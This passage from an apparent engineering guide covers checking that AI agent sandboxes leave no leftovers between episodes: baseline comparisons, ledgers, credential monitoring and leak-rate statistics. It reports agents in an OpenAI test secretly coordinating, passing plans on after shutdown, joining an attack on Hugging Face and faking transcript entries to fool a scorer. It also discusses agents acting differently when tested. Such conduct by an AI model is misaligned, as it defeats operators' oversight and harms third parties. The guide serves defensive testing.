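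Searching for an exact string misses text that software has reworded. For example, a summary of the memory store might drop the marker but keep the rest of the note. So the shop can also plant an invented fact, such as "the Leeds warehouse closes on Tuesdays", and ask the next agent when the warehouse closes.

A more demanding test measures whether leftovers change later results. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Amazon's service for running sandboxes while it trains coding agents. The service can reuse a sandbox to test one agent's code after another's. The developers planted leftovers and then graded code 787 times with each of two reset methods. A plain reset led to 64 wrong outcomes, while a method that compared the sandbox with a recorded baseline before reusing it led to none.

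### Comparing with the baseline

1. The shop starts a sandbox from its image and, before any agent uses it, records the files, installed packages, settings and running processes. For each file, it stores a fingerprint, a short code computed from the contents.
2. After a reset, it makes the same recording again.
3. Somebody investigates every difference.

Sandman's baseline covers the code repository, packages, system and home folders, environment settings, time zone and processes, because the developers had seen grading runs change these. If the service can't restore them, it deletes the sandbox. It also retires a sandbox after eight uses, or sooner if a result contradicts an earlier grading of the same work. The comparison covers only what the baseline recorded, and Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their tests don't show the baseline is complete.

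If the shop destroys the whole virtual machine each time, it should find few differences, and the comparison mainly confirms that the machine is new and that nobody has altered the image. The shop should make the recording from outside the sandbox where it can, because an agent could have replaced the program that lists the files. Some differences are normal, such as new log entries, but every exception the shop allows could hide a leftover.

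Settings need a live test as well. Amazon's team checked six sandboxes labeled as having no internet access, and all six could reach the internet. The software had accepted the label without installing the block, so comparing labels would not have revealed the problem.

### Reconciling accounts with a ledger

The ledger here is the harness's list of everything an episode asked to create or send, and what became of each item.

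1. The harness enters each request before sending it, then adds the outcome and any later removal.
2. After the clean-up, a program gets a full list from each of the shop's accounts of the servers, tokens, schedules, proposed code changes, stored notes, payments and sent messages.
3. The program matches these lists against the ledger. If something still exists that the ledger records as removed, the clean-up failed. If something has no entry, the agent or one of its creations bypassed the harness. If something has disappeared without a recorded removal, the clean-up may have deleted too much.
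4. The program repeats the comparison the next day to catch slow deletions and late arrivals.

Entering requests in advance matters because a request can succeed after the program that made it has given up. In one of Amazon's stress tests, 5,904 sandboxes remained until an automatic clean-up at the end of the run. At the peak, at least 4,181 more sandboxes were running than there were agents to use them. A ledger that recorded only successful replies would have missed sandboxes like these. Sandman now tracks such requests, but it doesn't regularly search for sandboxes without an owner, so an unanticipated kind of leak could still go unnoticed.

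The agent must not be able to edit the ledger. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), each episode starts with a fresh container and database, and the evaluator retrieves the ledger through a connection that requires the evaluator's credentials. Each entry contains a fingerprint of the previous one, so if an old entry is changed, it no longer matches the fingerprint in the next entry.

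### Watching for later activity

1. The shop gives each episode its own credentials and label.
2. When the episode ends, it adds them to a list of ended episodes.
3. It sets an alert for any later use of them in its cloud, code-hosting, email and order systems.
4. It keeps watching for longer than the longest schedule the agent could plausibly have set.

An attempt to use a cancelled token should trigger an alert even though it fails, because it shows that a copy of the token still exists somewhere. Monitoring that ends at five in the afternoon will miss the nightly job if it starts at two in the morning. No practical monitoring period would catch a job scheduled for next year, so the ledger check has to find that one.

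The alerts also work only if the leftover uses the episode's own credentials. If the nightly job runs under an administrator's account that several employees share, its actions look like theirs. If it runs at another company, in an account the shop doesn't know about, the shop has no log to read.

### What each check would catch

Suppose the shop's clean-up had failed completely and all nine items of the checkout repair remained.

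| Item | Marker | Baseline | Ledger | Later activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Changed files and packages | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| 2. Background process | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, at the next test order |
| 3. Test server | No | No | Yes | If it contacts the shop's systems |
| 4. Access token | No | No | Yes | If anything uses it |
| 5. Nightly job | No | No | Yes | Yes, after its next run |
| 6. Proposed code change | No | No | Yes | If someone edits or merges it |
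| 7. $40 refund | No | No | Shows that it went out | No |
| 8. Emails to 12 customers | No | No | Shows that they went out | Only if customers reply |
| 9. Note in the memory store | Yes | Only if the baseline includes the store | Yes | If an agent visibly relies on it |

The checks don't cover what other people did after the agent acted. The ledger can show that the shop sent a refund and 12 emails, but not whether a customer has spent the money or bought her lamp elsewhere. The checks also can't remove leftovers, so if one finds any, the shop has to repeat the teardown in the right order, starting with whatever could recreate the rest.

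### Agents running at the same time

The four checks test isolation over time, meaning that nothing unapproved passes from an ended episode to a later one. Isolation between agents running at the same time is a separate property. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026), which tests how agents' memories preserve their users' mistaken views, has a rule for each: no run can see anything from an earlier run, and parallel workers never share a writable memory store, cache or log.

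If episodes overlap and agents can communicate, a plan can outlast the agent that made it even when the operator resets every sandbox properly. Suppose agent A works from 2:00 to 4:00, agent B works from 3:00 to 5:00, and agent C starts at 4:30. At 3:50, A tells B its plan. At 4:00, the operator destroys A's sandbox, and every check on it passes. At 4:45, B tells C the plan. Further handoffs like these can keep the plan going indefinitely, although no agent runs for more than two hours.

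Something similar happened on a large scale in July 2026, when OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test with tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. Around 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examines the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

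METR notes that resetting one agent's container would have restored its memory to an earlier state but left its messages available to other agents. One agent gave its notes to a newer agent that had the same task and a larger budget, and the newer agent then coordinated hundreds of others. Some agents also arranged for information to reach the group after they had stopped running.

OpenAI had wiped an earlier set of shared messages on 6 July. It restarted its experiments on 7 July, and by the next evening the new agents were exchanging messages again. Deleting messages doesn't close the route agents use to exchange them, so new agents can use it again.

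This was a single incident, and it arose from unusual tasks, many impossible to complete as instructed. The investigators also relied heavily on AI systems to read the transcripts. But the basic count is probably a little low, if anything, because some messages went through channels outside their main dataset.

To test isolation between agents, the shop can plant a marker in one sandbox and search for it from another while both are running. It should also try to connect directly from one sandbox to the other. Amazon's team found in a live check that an unrelated program on the same cluster could run commands inside sandboxes whose outgoing traffic was blocked, because nothing checked who was connecting to them. The service now requires a separate access token for each sandbox.

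If the shop can't rule out communication, it can stop all overlapping agents together and clear everything they share before starting new ones. If episodes last two hours and start at different times, new work has to wait up to two hours while the last agents finish.

### What a clean result supports

Suppose the shop runs 300 independent trials of its clean-up and finds no leak. If the true leak rate is p, the chance of n clean trials in a row is

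(1 − p)ⁿ

After n trials without a leak, the 95 percent upper bound on the leak rate is about 3/n, or about 1 percent for 300 trials. At the upper bound, the shop would have had a 5 percent chance of seeing no leaks, and at any higher rate the chance would have been smaller. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule for samples larger than 30 to surgeons who report operations without complications.

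A 1 percent bound is loose for an operator running 1,000 episodes a day, because it allows up to ten leaks a day on average. Lowering the bound to one leak a day takes 3,000 clean trials.

The bound holds only if the trials are independent. Amazon's 787 clean gradings would give a bound of about 0.4 percent, but they covered only 86 tasks, and repeated gradings of one task are likely to succeed or fail together. Yan and colleagues therefore calculate the bound per task, which gives 3.4 percent. Similarly, the shop would learn little about the tax job from running the checkout repair 300 times with the same settings.

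The check must also be able to find a leak. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises medical researchers to ask, when a trial reports no harm, how thoroughly and for how long its investigators looked for it. If the shop's search finds only half of all leaks, 300 clean trials are consistent with a leak rate of up to 2 percent instead of 1 percent. The shop can estimate the share of leaks its search finds by deliberately leaving things behind and counting how many the checks find.

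Even a careful result applies only to the routes and kinds of leftover that the trials covered. *DreamBench-SWE* (2026), a test of memory in coding agents, states such limits clearly. Its developers set aside their first results after an audit showed that the agents were inadequately isolated. They now check for contamination in two ways, and they claim isolation for files but not for the network. A team that reports "no leaks" should be as specific, and should repeat the trials whenever it changes its image, harness or provider.

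### Agents that behave differently in tests

The 3/n bound assumes that real episodes leak at the same rate as trials. That assumption is reasonable for accidental leftovers if the trials resemble real work, but it fails if the agent can tell when it is being tested. Suppose an agent never leaves anything behind in tests but does so in 20 percent of real episodes. It would pass any number of trials, and the calculated bound would keep shrinking while the real rate stayed at 20 percent.

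The bound also fails if the tests omit a route. An agent trying to make its effects last will pick the best route still open, so clean results on four routes are weak evidence that an untested fifth is closed.

The OpenAI incident shows that agents may put a lot of effort into defeating a check. Many of the agents believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts. At least a fifth of the agents in METR's dataset showed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, and about 7 percent of the transcripts contained faked entries. All the fakes the investigators found were small experiments. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents reasoned about fooling the scorer, not people, and were wrong about how it worked. An agent with a reason to hide leftovers from an operator could use the same skills, though the incident isn't evidence that these agents would have done so.

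The shop can reduce the difference between tests and real work by running the baseline, ledger and activity checks on every real episode. For the marker check, the harness can plant markers during ordinary jobs without telling the agent. The shop can also pay people to try to get a marker past the boundary by any route. If they haven't succeeded after a month, that is better evidence about a determined agent than another thousand routine trials, though it doesn't give a numerical bound.

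### Scoring what a memory system does with changes

If the operator keeps a memory store between episodes, the sandbox must be empty and the store must also handle deletions and withdrawn permissions correctly. Ding and colleagues propose testing this with the Always-On Evaluation Protocol, whose first version is AOEP-v0. It scores how a system's stored state changes, not how well the system answers questions.

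The tester feeds the system events one at a time. In one example, a user saves a billing detail, the system restarts and receives the same request again, a colleague proposes a different value, and the user asks to delete the detail. Each event includes information that ordinary notes leave out, such as its source, how much to trust it, what it replaces and which permissions were in force. Afterwards, the tester asks neutral questions, reconstructs the final state from the answers and checks it against fixed rules, disregarding any claim by the system that it behaved correctly.

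The protocol gives two scores. One counts the obligations a system meets, such as recording a deletion, refusing an action whose permission has lapsed, or logging a rollback. The other counts the leak checks it passes, such as not revealing a deleted value. In a pilot, Ding and colleagues ran seven systems through nine patterns of events.

| System | Obligations met, of 15 | Leak checks passed, of 41 |
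|---|---|---|
| Reference program that applies the protocol's rules | 15 | 41 |
| No memory | 0 | 41 |
| Three systems that keep the full text of events | 7 each | 40 each |
| Two systems that keep only extracted facts | 4 and 3 | 38 and 36 |

The row for no memory shows why one combined score would mislead. A system that stores nothing can't leak anything, so it passes every leak check without doing anything useful. An agent passes for the same reason after a strict reset. The shop wants a clean leak score at the boundary, but that score doesn't show that the shop's own records of deletions and permissions are correct.

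The three full-text systems failed to meet the same obligations, although they searched their text in different ways. None had a place to store a current list of permissions or a record of rollbacks. Changing the language model that read the text didn't help. Four small models met between four and seven obligations when given every event.

The pilot establishes little beyond that. The researchers wrote both the rules and the reference program, so its perfect score shows only that a program can meet the obligations. The other systems lacked the fields the protocol checks, which made many of their failures likely from the start. Ding and colleagues say that stronger claims would require adding those fields to a system that extracts facts and rerunning the test, which they haven't done. They also didn't measure how long recovery takes or whether it repeats outside actions, such as sending a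 second refund.

The shop can still use the method for item 9. It can save a test note, replace it with a second version, delete the note and restart the memory system. It can then ask an agent about the note's subject and check whether either version affects the answer.
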